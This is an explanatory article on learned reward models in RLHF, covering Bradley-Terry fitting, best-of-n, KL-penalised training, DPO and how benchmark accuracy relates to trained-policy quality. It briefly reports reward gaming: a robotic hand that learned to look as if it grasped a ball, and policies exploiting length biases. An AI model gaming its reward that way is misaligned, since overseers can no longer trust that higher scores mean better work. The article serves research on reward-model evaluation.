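# Using a learned quality score as a training reward: what discrimination accuracy does and does not show

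## What is a learned quality score, and how does it become a training reward?

A learned quality score is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an output and returns one number estimating how good the output is as a response to that prompt. Developers of large language models (systems that write text one word or word fragment at a time) fit such scores to records of which of two answers people preferred. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and a learned score used in it is called a reward model. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) explains that its appeal lies in problems that are hard to specify. For example, most people can tell which of two answers helped them more, even though nobody can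 write down a formula for a helpful answer.

Developers usually check a learned score by counting how often it ranks the better of two answers higher, then use the score as the target of training. How well accuracy on this check predicts success in training is an open empirical question, and understanding it requires knowing the steps between the two.

### Fitting a score to comparisons

In this simplified example, a language model can give only four answers to the prompt "How long should I boil an egg for a soft yolk?" Answer A is "six minutes, then straight into cold water", B is "six minutes", C is a long paragraph about eggs that ends with "somewhere between four and twelve minutes", and D is "twenty minutes". Before any training on the score, the model gives A 10% of the time, B 30%, C 40% and D 20%. The *policy* is the model under training, viewed as a probability distribution over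 outputs, so these four probabilities are the policy for this prompt. Real policies have vastly more possible outputs, but using four makes the arithmetic easy to follow.

An annotator now sees two of the answers side by side and picks one. The prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer together make a preference pair, and four answers yield up to six such pairs. In the classic recipe, the starting model writes both answers and a person chooses. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, notes that the ranking can also come from automatic checks or another language model's judgement. Annotators often grade on a scale such as one to five, but according to Lambert, the most common practice is to record only which answer they preferred and discard how strongly they preferred it.

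To get from choices to numbers, developers need an assumption about how quality produces choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Each answer has a hidden strength, and the probability that one answer beats another is its share of their combined strength. If we write the strength as e raised to the power of a score r, the probability becomes

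P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 that passes through one half at z = 0. Say that the scores are 2 for A, 1 for B, 0 for C and −1 for D. Then A beats B with probability σ(1), about 73%, and beats D with probability σ(3), about 95%. The model thus leaves room for disagreement: roughly one annotator in four would take the terse answer over the fuller one.

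Nobody knows the scores in advance, of course. Developers take a language model, attach a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of the text into a single number, and adjust the parameters until the recorded choices look as probable as possible. For a pair with preferred output y⁺ and dispreferred output y⁻ on prompt x, the quantity to minimise is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

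averaged over the dataset. A pair with equal scores costs 0.69. If the preferred answer leads by one point the cost falls to 0.31, and if it trails by one point the cost rises to 1.31. The loss therefore depends on the size of the lead as well as on its sign, whereas the usual accuracy test looks at the sign alone. (Lambert also covers scores of other kinds, among them models that estimate the probability that a final answer is correct and models that grade each step of a chain of reasoning. The Bradley-Terry score is the most common.)

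The formula contains only differences between scores. If we add 10 to all four scores, they become 12, 11, 10 and 9, but the difference between any two answers, which Gaikwad (2025) calls the margin in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, stays the same because (r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c) = r(A) − r(B). The predicted probabilities and losses don't change either, so the preference data do not favor either set of scores. The constant may even differ from prompt to prompt, so a score of 2 on the egg question and 5 on a question about tax law does not imply that the tax answer is better. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had to shift each reward model so that the starting policy's average score was zero before they could compare several of them.

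### Best-of-n selection

The simplest way to use the score leaves the language model's parameters alone. Draw n outputs from the starting policy, which we can call π₀, score each of them, and keep the winner:

y_best = the yᵢ among y₁, …, yₙ with the highest r(x, yᵢ).

If four draws produce A, B, C and D, the user sees A. Malik and colleagues class best-of-n as an inference-time method because it uses extra computation when the model answers. Developers can also fine-tune a model on the selected answers. Either way, the procedure defines a new policy with its own probabilities, and we can ask how far it is from π₀.

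The standard measure of that distance is the KL divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's new probability to its old probability, averaged over outputs of the new policy π.

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average over y drawn from π of log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The literature's usual expression for best-of-n is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

which gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 4.55 for n = 256. A short calculation shows where it comes from. Give each output a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the policy's outputs that score no higher. A single draw has a uniformly distributed rank, while the highest of n draws has density n·u^(n−1). The logarithm of that density averages log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u), and under the new density log u averages −1/n. Distance grows only with the logarithm of n, so going from 16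 samples to 256 adds just 2.7 nats.

The formula treats ranks as continuous, but real outputs are discrete. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula gives an upper bound on the true divergence, although several earlier papers had used it as an equality. In the egg question with n = 4, the true divergence is 0.57 nats and the formula gives 0.64. With n = 256, the procedure returns A practically every time, and a policy that always returns A has a divergence of log(1/0.1) = 2.30 nats from the starting policy, about half of what the formula gives. The paper also proved that if no output has a starting probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. The formula can overstate the divergence substantially for one-word answers, but for a paragraph of text, where any exact wording might have a probability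 below one in a hundred million, the error is at most about 0.001 nats at n = 256.

### Policy gradient with a KL penalty

The procedure that most people mean by RLHF does change the model's parameters. Its objective is to find the policy π that maximises

average of r(x, y) over prompts x and outputs y drawn from π, minus β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

The number β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the starting policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for this penalty in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It keeps the policy near the kind of output on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. Developers often subtract the penalty from the reward, so that the reward for each output is r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ). At the first step π equals π₀, so the penalty is zero.

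Training then runs in a loop. The current policy writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and the optimiser moves the parameters in the direction

advantage(y) × ∇ log π(y | x).

The gradient term ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in parameter space that makes output y more likely, and the advantage is the output's reward minus a baseline. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In RLOO, one of the simpler variants, the baseline is the mean reward of the other outputs drawn for the same prompt. If the four draws are again A, B, C and D, A has a reward of 2 and the others have a mean of 0, so A's advantage is 2. B gets 0.67, C gets −0.67 and D gets −2. PPO, the algorithm behind much of the early work, learns a separate model to estimate the baseline and limits the size of each update. GRPO subtracts the mean of the whole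 group and divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes the weight of each comparison.

For a fixed score and a fixed β, one can write down the policy that this training aims at:

π_opt(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Every answer keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. The table sets this optimum beside best-of-4 for the egg question.

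| | Learned score | Starting policy | Best-of-4 | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 2 | 10% | 34% | 36% | 67% |
| Answer B | 1 | 30% | 53% | 40% | 27% |
| Answer C | 0 | 40% | 13% | 20% | 5% |
| Answer D | −1 | 20% | 0.2% | 4% | 0.3% |
| Mean score | | 0.30 | 1.21 | 1.09 | 1.62 |
| KL from start, in nats | | 0 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 1.14 |

Halving β nearly doubles the share of A and moves the policy about three times as far from its starting point. Adding 10 to every score would change only the mean scores in the table, because the extra factor e^(10/β) multiplies the weight of all four answers equally and cancels when we divide by Z(x). Rafailov and colleagues state the general result that two reward functions have the same optimal policy if they differ only by a function of the prompt. An actual training run may not reach the optimum, since it uses a finite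 number of samples and usually stops when the developers choose.

### Labelling pairs for direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, reaches for the same optimum without the loop of sampling and scoring. Rafailov and colleagues took the formula for π_opt and solved it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π_opt(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is very expensive to compute for a real language model, because it sums over every possible output. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it is one of those constants that drop out of the Bradley-Terry model. Substituting the right-hand side into the Bradley-Terry loss, and putting the policy under training in the place of π_opt, leaves

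DPO loss = −log σ( β log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) ),

which developers can minimise by ordinary gradient descent on a dataset of pairs. Take the pair in which A is preferred to D, with β = 1. At the start both ratios equal one and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of A to 20% and halves that of D to 10%, the loss drops to 0.22.

In the original DPO method, people supply the labels and there is no separate reward model. A learned score can replace the human labels. Developers sample several answers, score them, and record the higher-scoring one of each pair as preferred. Lambert describes a variant in which a reward model labels new outputs this way during training, and he adds that most popular datasets for DPO and related methods now use a strong language model's judgments instead of human ones. These labels record which answer scored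 higher but not by how much, so "A over B" and "A over D" are treated the same even if B scored much closer to A than D did.

### A gold reward in place of people

Checking whether any of this improved the answers requires a standard other than the score that drove the training. Human judgement is the obvious standard, but it is expensive. Gao and colleagues wanted to trace how quality changes over the whole course of optimisation. They point out that estimating preference probabilities accurately takes many labels, that the effects are often small, and that fitting a curve requires measurements at many points. They therefore used a large reward model in place of human judges. This *gold* model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's earlier work on InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions. For each of 100,000 pairs of outputs, they recorded the one with the higher gold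 score as preferred. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then used best-of-n or PPO to maximise the score from a smaller model, the *proxy* reward, and measured the gold score of the resulting outputs. This setup allows "true quality" to be computed for any output at almost no cost, and many later experiments depend on it.

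The gold-model set-up also simplifies the problem. Gao and colleagues name as their main limitation that it covers only the mismatch between the proxy and the labels, not the one between the labels and what people actually want. Human labellers sometimes choose an option that only appears to match their intent. In a well-known case, a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. A gold model cannot reproduce that failure, because its labels are correct by definition in the experiment. Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models may resemble one another. Their gold and proxy models share an architecture, so the results would not reveal a blind spot common to both. The gold labels are also deterministic, so the gold model always ranks A and B in the same order, although two people might disagree. Gao and colleagues tried sampling the labels at random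 and found the results noisier.

### Two claims about one score

Suppose a gold model rates B highest, because the user asked for a time and B gives one, and otherwise agrees with the learned score. The learned score then orders five of the six pairs correctly, so we can fairly say that *the score separates good outputs from bad*. This claim is about a fixed collection of outputs, which usually existed before training began, and a set of labelled pairs is enough to test it.

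That *training on the score makes outputs better* is a different claim. Testing it requires optimising a policy against the score and then judging the policy's answers by some means other than the score. In the egg example, a policy trained with a very small β ends up giving A almost every time, so the one pair that the score misranks determines which answer the policy learns to give. This does little harm, because A is a good answer. If the score had instead put the rambling answer C first and otherwise kept the gold model's order, it would still have ranked four of the six pairs correctly, but the same training would have led the policy to give C almost every time. Malik and colleagues conclude that good accuracy on a benchmark is necessary but not sufficient for strong RLHF training.

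## What does a discrimination test measure?

A discrimination test measures how often the learned score correctly orders outputs whose relative quality people or automatic checks have already determined. The three common ways of counting this can give different results.

### Pairwise accuracy, best-of-4 accuracy and AUROC

*Discrimination accuracy*, or pairwise accuracy, is the most common. For a set D of labelled pairs it is

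accuracy = (number of pairs in D with r(x, y⁺) > r(x, y⁻)) / (number of pairs in D),

and a coin toss gets 50%. In the egg question, the learned score that misranks only A and B gets five pairs out of six, or 83%.

*Best-of-4 accuracy* uses one correct answer and three wrong ones per prompt, and the learned score succeeds only if it ranks the correct answer first. Malik and colleagues chose this format for most of RewardBench 2 because chance is then 25%, which leaves more room between guessing and a good result. The format is also stricter. A score that ranks the correct answer above each wrong one 85% of the time will rank it above all three 55% of the time if its mistakes all fall on different prompts, and up to 85% of the time if they fall on the same ones. Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on its pairwise predecessor, and the format may explain part of that drop,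 along with the harder questions.

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, requires each output to be labelled good or bad. The curve plots the share of good outputs scoring above a cut-off against the share of bad outputs scoring above it, as the cut-off moves from the highest score to the lowest. The area under it equals the probability that a random good output outscores a random bad one, with ties counted as half. If the good outputs score 2 and 0.5 and the bad ones score 1 and −1, the good output scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. The two outputs in a pair do not have to answer the same prompt.

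A score can do well on one measure and badly on another. *SWE-RM* (2025), a study of reward models for software-engineering agents, compares two scorers that gave nearly identical gains when used to pick the best of several attempts, but only one of them reliably separated successful attempts from failed ones over the whole range.

All three measures depend only on the order of the scores. If f is a strictly increasing function, then f(a) > f(b) exactly when a > b, so replacing every score r with f(r) changes no comparison. We could divide the egg scores by 1,000, which makes them 0.002, 0.001, 0 and −0.001, and every accuracy figure would stay the same. But training would change a great deal. If the initial policy gives answer A 10% of the time and β = 1, the optimal policy would give it 10.02% of the time instead of 36%. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) stress in *What Makes a Reward Model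 a Good Teacher?* that accuracy does not depend on how far apart the scores are. The function f can even differ from prompt to prompt without affecting pairwise or best-of-4 accuracy, although it can then change an AUROC that mixes prompts.

Rounding is not strictly increasing, because it creates ties. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) describes a language model that graded answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 distinct values. Roughly two-thirds of the comparisons between similar candidates ended in a tie. The model agreed with the reference labels on 67.6% of the pairs it scored differently, but its accuracy across all pairs was only 55.2% when each tie counted as half correct. An accuracy figure therefore needs a note on how the tester counted ties.

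### Accuracy on which pairs?

Razin and colleagues define accuracy for a score, a prompt and a distribution over pairs of outputs, so the same score can have a very different accuracy if the distribution changes. In the egg question, the score gets only A against B wrong, so its accuracy is 83% when all six pairs count equally. If we instead draw two answers from the starting policy and ignore draws that match, A against B comes up only 9% of the time and accuracy rises to 91%. After the policy is trained to its optimum at β = 0.5, it gives A 67% of the time and B 27%. A against B then makes up 79% of the non-matching pairs, and accuracy falls to 21%. The policy's answers are still fine, since A and B are both good, but training has removed most of the comparisons that the score got right.

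A benchmark's average accuracy can hide this kind of difference. Suppose a learned score is 98% accurate on pairs of answers from different models and 72% accurate on pairs from the same model. Its average accuracy would be 85% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each, and about 95% on one with nine cross-model pairs for every same-model pair. Training on one policy's samples compares only outputs of that policy, so 72% is the better guide to how well the score can discriminate there.

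Cross-model pairs are common because they are easy to produce. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) explain in *RM-Bench* that benchmark builders often have a strong language model write the better answer and a weak one write the worse. A score can then do well by detecting the strong model's style. *RM-Bench* instead uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to write both answers to its chat, code and maths questions. The code and maths pairs come close to what a policy produces in training, because Liu and colleagues sampled several answers and used unit tests or known solutions to find a right one and a wrong one. For chat, they prompted the model to insert factual errors, which may not resemble the errors it makes unprompted. Nemotron-340B-Reward, a very large reward model for its time, scored 69.5% on the whole benchmark.

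Accuracy also depends on the type of question. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top reward model in Malik and colleagues' results, averages 84.1% over six domains. It gets 98.4% at spotting off-topic answers but 66.3% at checking whether an answer obeys a precise instruction, such as avoiding the letter "u". For a developer who wants to train a policy to follow instructions, the 66.3% is more relevant than the average.

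### Easy prompts and good answers

Pooling outputs from many prompts can make a score look much better at comparing answers than it is. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the goal is to predict which of a software agent's attempts will fail. The agent tried two programming tasks ten times each, solving the easy task nine times and the hard task once. A predictor that ignores the attempts gives each one a failure score of 0.1 on the easy task and 0.9 on the hard task.

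Pairing each of the ten failures with each of the ten successes gives 100 comparisons. The predictor ranks 81 of them correctly, all between a failure on the hard task and a success on the easy one. It gets one wrong, between the easy task's failure and the hard task's success. The other 18 are between attempts at the same task, which tie and count as half each. The AUROC is therefore (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, but within each task it is 0.50.

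Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the general relation as

AUROC_pooled = λ × AUROC_within + (1 − λ) × AUROC_between,

where λ is the share of good-bad comparisons in which both outputs answer the same problem. In the example λ is 0.18, but it shrinks quickly as the number of problems grows. In the datasets that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed, λ was below 0.0007, so the pooled figure said almost nothing about attempts at the same task. Bulut found that a measure of problem difficulty, which ignored the text of the solution, reached a pooled AUROC of 0.873 on 192,000 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) tested whether a language model's confidence in its own words predicts a correct answer. The pooled AUROC was 0.80, against 0.58 for answers to the same question. These studies concern predictors of success,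 not reward models, but the formula holds for any score.

Training makes little use of the between-prompt part. In RLOO, anything the score adds equally to every answer to a prompt cancels when the algorithm subtracts its baseline. Best-of-n and score-labelled DPO pairs also compare answers to the same prompt. In Landesberg's test of 5,000 prompts with four answers each, a language-model judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, but 0.27 after he removed each prompt's average. When the judge chose among the four answers, it achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have.

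Some decisions, such as which 30% of a large dataset to keep, require comparing responses to different prompts. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) compares matched reward models trained with and without a term that ties each prompt's average score to its average human rating. At the larger of two model sizes, the model without the term was slightly more accurate within prompts (76.1% against 75.3%), but it selected responses that people had rated 0.12 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4. A developer therefore needs within-prompt accuracy to choose a training reward and a test across prompts to choose a data filter.

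Even when we measure each group of answers separately, the average can mislead. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) reports a reward model's AUROC for each group with both correct and incorrect answers. The median was 0.92, but the mean was 0.79 because about a fifth of the groups were at or below 0.7. A reward model with those results could work well as a training reward on most prompts but poorly on a sizeable minority.

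### Complete reasoning or just a correct answer?

*RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies decisions that apply written rules to a case, such as whether a transaction complies with a rule manual. A language model reasons in writing and then gives its decision. Zhao, Xu and colleagues call the stated grounds the *warrant*, and they count a warrant as complete if the response passes five checks, which cover its use of rules, its judgement of each condition, its evidence, how it combines these, and the final decision. They trained a reward model, Warrant-RM, to predict completeness. Its AUROC is about 80% over all answers, but only about 69% when it has to distinguish complete from incomplete warrants among answers with a correct decision.

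The check on the final decision helps explain the gap. Any response with a wrong decision automatically counts as having an incomplete warrant, so a score can do better than chance over all answers just by detecting wrong decisions. Zhao and colleagues also trained a model that saw the prompt and the decision without the reasoning. It still reached 67% at predicting whether the reasoning was complete, but only 52% among correct answers, barely above chance. The warrant labels did teach Warrant-RM more than whether a decision was correct, though. A matched model that read the same reasoning but was trained only on the correctness of decisions reached 59% among correct answers, ten points less than Warrant-RM.

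The 69% is more relevant for a strong policy. The most accurate of the six language models in the study decided correctly 87.7% of the time. At that rate, both answers would be correct in at least three-quarters of random pairs of its answers to the same prompt. But the 69% is not a within-prompt figure either, because Zhao and colleagues computed AUROC over all the prompts in each combination of task and input format before averaging.

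The study did compare answers to the same prompt in a best-of-16 test. Warrant-RM raised the share of complete warrants from 51.0% to 60.7%, while the matched model trained on decisions raised it to 59.5%. A ten-point lead in AUROC thus corresponded to a lead of 1.2 points in selection, or 2.2 points if we count only groups that contained both complete and incomplete warrants. The study did not train a policy on the score, so we don't know how much difference the lead would make in training.

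### Shortcuts

Suppose the better answer is also the longer one in 70% of a benchmark's pairs. A score that only counts words would then be 70% accurate, but if we used it as a training reward, the policy would learn to write longer answers regardless of their content. A learned score with 72% accuracy on the same benchmark is 22 points above chance but only two points above the word count.

Liu and colleagues designed their benchmark to show whether style affects a score's ability to pick the right answer. They wrote each right and wrong answer in three styles (concise, detailed, and detailed with headings and other formatting), giving nine comparisons per prompt. The right answer is more elaborate in three comparisons, the wrong answer is more elaborate in three, and the styles match in the other three. A score based only on how elaborate an answer is would get 100% when the right answer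 is more elaborate and 0% when the wrong one is. Skywork-Reward, among the best reward models in 2024, got 46.6% when the wrong answer was more elaborate, slightly worse than guessing.

In one example, a reward model scored explanations of Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment that illustrates quantum superposition. It gave a correct one-sentence explanation 4.48. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" replaced by "entanglement", which makes it wrong. A longer version of the wrong sentence got 4.66. An accuracy test counts the 0.01 margin between the first two answers as a full success.

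Longer answers are sometimes better because they contain more, so a score that favours length is not always wrong. Reporting accuracy separately for pairs in which the shorter answer is better would show whether the score favours length even when it shouldn't.

### Noisy labels and small samples

People disagree about which answer is better, which limits how accurate any score can be. Suppose that annotators judge the egg answers exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts from scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Averaged over the six pairs, two annotators would agree with each other 72% of the time. The true scores would match a single annotator's choice 82% of the time, and no other score could be expected to do better on fresh labels. Agreement between annotators is therefore a practical guide to the maximum accuracy, although a score that captures the majority view can match individual choices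 somewhat more often than annotators match each other. An accuracy of 80% would be close to the best possible on these labels, but it would be mediocre on maths problems with verified answers.

Random labelling errors pull measured accuracy towards 50%. Systematic errors can push it in either direction. For example, if the labels favour long answers, a learned score with the same bias will look better than it is. Zhao and colleagues had people review 360 of their automatic labels and found 84.2% agreement. The errors were lopsided, since only 78.5% of the warrants that the reviewers considered complete had been labelled complete.

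A limited number of pairs adds sampling error. For an accuracy p measured on n independent pairs, the approximate 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

An accuracy of 85% on 500 pairs has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way. If half of those pairs come from a single model and the score is 72% accurate on them, the margin for that half is nearly 6 points. The instruction-following result of 66.3% above is based on 160 prompts, so its margin is about 7 points.

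The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, but pairs from the same prompt often aren't. If 500 pairs come from only 50 prompts, and the score tends to rank all ten pairs for a prompt correctly or all ten incorrectly, the margin approaches 10 points. Landesberg therefore resamples whole prompts when he computes his intervals. Zhao and colleagues resample groups of related cases, because their 17,280 test responses come from only 90 cases in 76 groups.

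### From a good result to a training benefit

If a learned score does well on held-out pairs, with length controlled and enough prompts, we know that it carries information about the labels on that distribution of pairs, and that a higher score there usually goes with a better label. If the test includes very bad answers, we also know whether the score can reject them. Landesberg's judge was poor at choosing among reasonable answers, but it was nearly perfect at telling an ordinary answer from one by a model instructed to be unhelpful. That may be enough for a developer who only wants to filter out very bad answers.

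To conclude that training on the score will make a policy better, we need several further assumptions, and whether they hold in practice is an empirical matter:

1. The labels reflect what the developers want from the policy, including qualities that annotators may have missed.
2. The accuracy carries over to the training prompts and to pairs of outputs from the policy itself. Developers can test this directly by labelling some of those pairs.
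3. It continues to hold as the policy changes. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, point out that training takes the policy towards outputs increasingly unlike the reward model's data, so the reward model has to extrapolate.
4. The worst mistakes are not at the top of the ranking, as they were for the score that put the rambling egg answer first.
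5. The scores of likely outputs are far enough apart for the policy to learn at a useful speed, and the size of each gap bears some relation to the difference in quality.
6. The training algorithm, with its particular KL penalty and computing budget, turns higher rewards into behaviour that also appears on new prompts, without damaging abilities that the score does not measure.

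## How well does accuracy predict the quality of the trained policy?

Several research groups have tested the link directly by measuring the accuracy of a number of learned scores, using each score to select answers or train a policy, and checking whether the more accurate scores gave better results. They usually summarise the outcome as a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the results follow a straight line, and Spearman's measures how well two rankings agree. The published values range from 0.87 down to about zero, and a few are negative. Much of the disagreement arises because accuracy is useful for ruling out scores that are too poor to use, but much less useful for choosing among several decent ones, particularly for training.

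### Scores with deliberately flipped labels

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model from Meta. They used the same set of about 112,000 preference pairs each time but flipped a different share of the labels, so that the models would vary in quality. They then used each model in turn as the gold reward, the known standard for judging the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 gold-proxy pairs. A proxy's accuracy was the share of answer pairs in RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, that it ordered as the gold model did.

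They optimised Llama-3-8B-Instruct itself against each score in two ways, by best-of-n with n = 1,280 and by PPO without a KL penalty. To compare the results they used a quantity that they call the normalised drop ratio:

NDR = (G(π) − G(π₀)) / (G(π\*) − G(π₀)).

Here G is a policy's average gold reward, π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy optimised against the proxy, and π\* is the policy optimised against the gold reward with the same settings. If the starting policy averages 1.0, the gold-trained policy 3.0 and the proxy-trained policy 2.5, the ratio is 0.75. A higher ratio means a better policy, although the name suggests a loss and Wen and colleagues present the ratio as an estimate of "regret". A ratio of 1 means that training on the proxy worked as well as training on the gold reward, and a negative ratio means that training on the proxy made the policy worse.

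The Spearman correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues also tested how well a developer would do by always picking the most accurate proxy. They ranked the nine resulting policies and averaged the reciprocal of the chosen policy's rank (1 for the best policy, one half for the second best, and so on). The average was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO. Choosing at random among nine would give 0.31, so accuracy was clearly useful, but the most accurate proxy often did not produce the best policy. Proxies with similar accuracy also led to quite different results.

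These numbers are best treated as rough, because the 90 pairs come from only ten reward models and so hold much less information than 90 independent comparisons would. The PPO figure is also unstable. In an appendix on the KL penalty, Wen and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.48 for PPO without a penalty, apparently the same set-up that gave 0.61, and they do not explain the difference. The correlation was 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05 and 0.63 with a penalty of 0.10.

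Random flips are also an unusually simple fault. They make a score noisier but don't give it a consistent bias that a policy could learn to exploit, such as a tendency to rate long answers too highly.

### The same scores in best-of-16 and in PPO

Malik and colleagues tested reward models closer to those that developers use. Their best-of-n test included 113 reward models, some already public and some newly trained, with a wide range of scores on RewardBench 2. The policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model fine-tuned on example answers but not yet on preferences. It wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven test sets, which included mathematics, coding, factual recall and instruction following. Each reward model picked one answer per prompt, and the researchers measured how good the picks were. The Pearson correlation between the reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 and the average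 results of their picks was 0.87.

The correlation of 0.87 is the highest in any of these experiments, and it depends partly on the choice of policy. Malik and colleagues also generated answers with stronger models, but so many of the 16 answers were then correct that choosing among them revealed little about the reward model. The 0.87 therefore applies to selection from a fairly weak policy, where choosing well can improve results a lot.

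They then ran PPO with each of 17 reward models, always starting from the same Tulu policy, and averaged each run's scores over nine tasks. The starting policy scored 54.1. In the table, the best-of-16 and PPO columns average different sets of tasks, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
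| Same base model family and prompts as the policy | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Same, but trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Different base model | 3 | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Different training prompts | 2 | 65.8 to 67.1 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |

Among the nine matched reward models, a difference of almost 19 points on the benchmark made almost no difference to the trained policy. The best result, 60.7, came from a reward model that scored 55.5. Malik and colleagues note that Ivison and colleagues found a similar levelling-off in 2024. Part of the levelling-off may come from Malik and colleagues' choice to report the best checkpoint over a range of training settings, which hides any damage that a score does later in training or under less favourable settings.

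The results for mismatched reward models are more surprising. The reward model with the highest benchmark score of all 17, at 72.6, trained a policy that reached only 54.5, barely above the starting policy's score. A flipped-label reward model with a benchmark score of 22.1 trained a policy that reached 54.2. Yet the 72.6 model was the best of the 17 at choosing among the starting policy's own answers. Its base, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, is also closely related to the Tulu policy, since both come from the same Llama 3.1 base model and differ only in later training. Lowering the KL penalty did not close the gap.

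Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for PPO should share its lineage with the policy. They advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model and prompts instead of downloading the reward model. The advice is sensible, but the experiment doesn't fully establish that mismatched lineage caused the poor results. Every run started from a Tulu policy, so these three Llama-based reward models might be poor training rewards for any policy. Using them to train a Llama Instruct policy would help separate the two explanations.

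The "Ties" questions in RewardBench 2 test the gaps between scores as well as their order. Each question has several correct answers, as in "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model has to score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between correct and incorrect answers has to be larger than the spread among the correct ones. Suppose that "red" scores 3.0, "green" 2.6 and the wrong answer "brown" 1.0. The correct answers are 0.4 apart and the gap down to "brown" is 1.6, so the reward model passes. If "green" scored 1.2 instead, the order would still be right, but the reward would favor "red" over "green" much more strongly than "green" over "brown". Ties results correlated less strongly with best-of-16 outcomes than results on most of the benchmark did. This is weak evidence against the test, because best-of-n ignores the size of the gaps and none of the seven test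 sets measures this skill.

### Human votes after training

Both experiments so far evaluated the final policy automatically. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead introduces a benchmark built around human votes. It contains 16,038 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between answers from two anonymous models. It also has 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each, and these answers were checked automatically for correctness.

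In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues trained nine policies, each with a different reward model, to find out which benchmark results matter. The starting policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model labelled chosen and rejected answers, and the team trained a copy of the starting policy on those labels with DPO. They then put the nine policies and three untouched models on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes. A Bradley-Terry fit turned the votes into one rating per model.

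The starting policy had a rating of 1178, with a 95% interval of about 10 points either way. Training with the best of the nine reward models, Athene-RM-70B, raised the rating to 1216. Training with four of the others left it between 1172 and 1176, which is no improvement. If the ratings follow the usual chess-style scale, the best trained policy would beat the worst in about 56% of votes, so the differences are real but small.

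Accuracy on the human votes predicted these ratings better than any of the other metrics did. The accuracies Frick and colleagues published for the benchmark's harder prompts have a Pearson correlation of about 0.71 with the nine ratings, but with only nine points, the 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.9. The two most accurate reward models, both from the Athene family, also produced the two best policies, and without them the correlation drops to 0.28. Accuracies on these prompts covered a narrow range, from 56.6% to 66.6%, and a rule based only on length got 59.8%.

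The benchmark votes and the final votes also come from the same website, so a reward model that has learned Arena users' tastes, including in style, will do well on both. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the final ratings for style, the ratings' correlations with human-vote metrics fell slightly, while those with correctness metrics did not change. They also found that scores on the older RewardBench correlated negatively with outcome among the top reward models.

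### Which accuracy figure predicts best?

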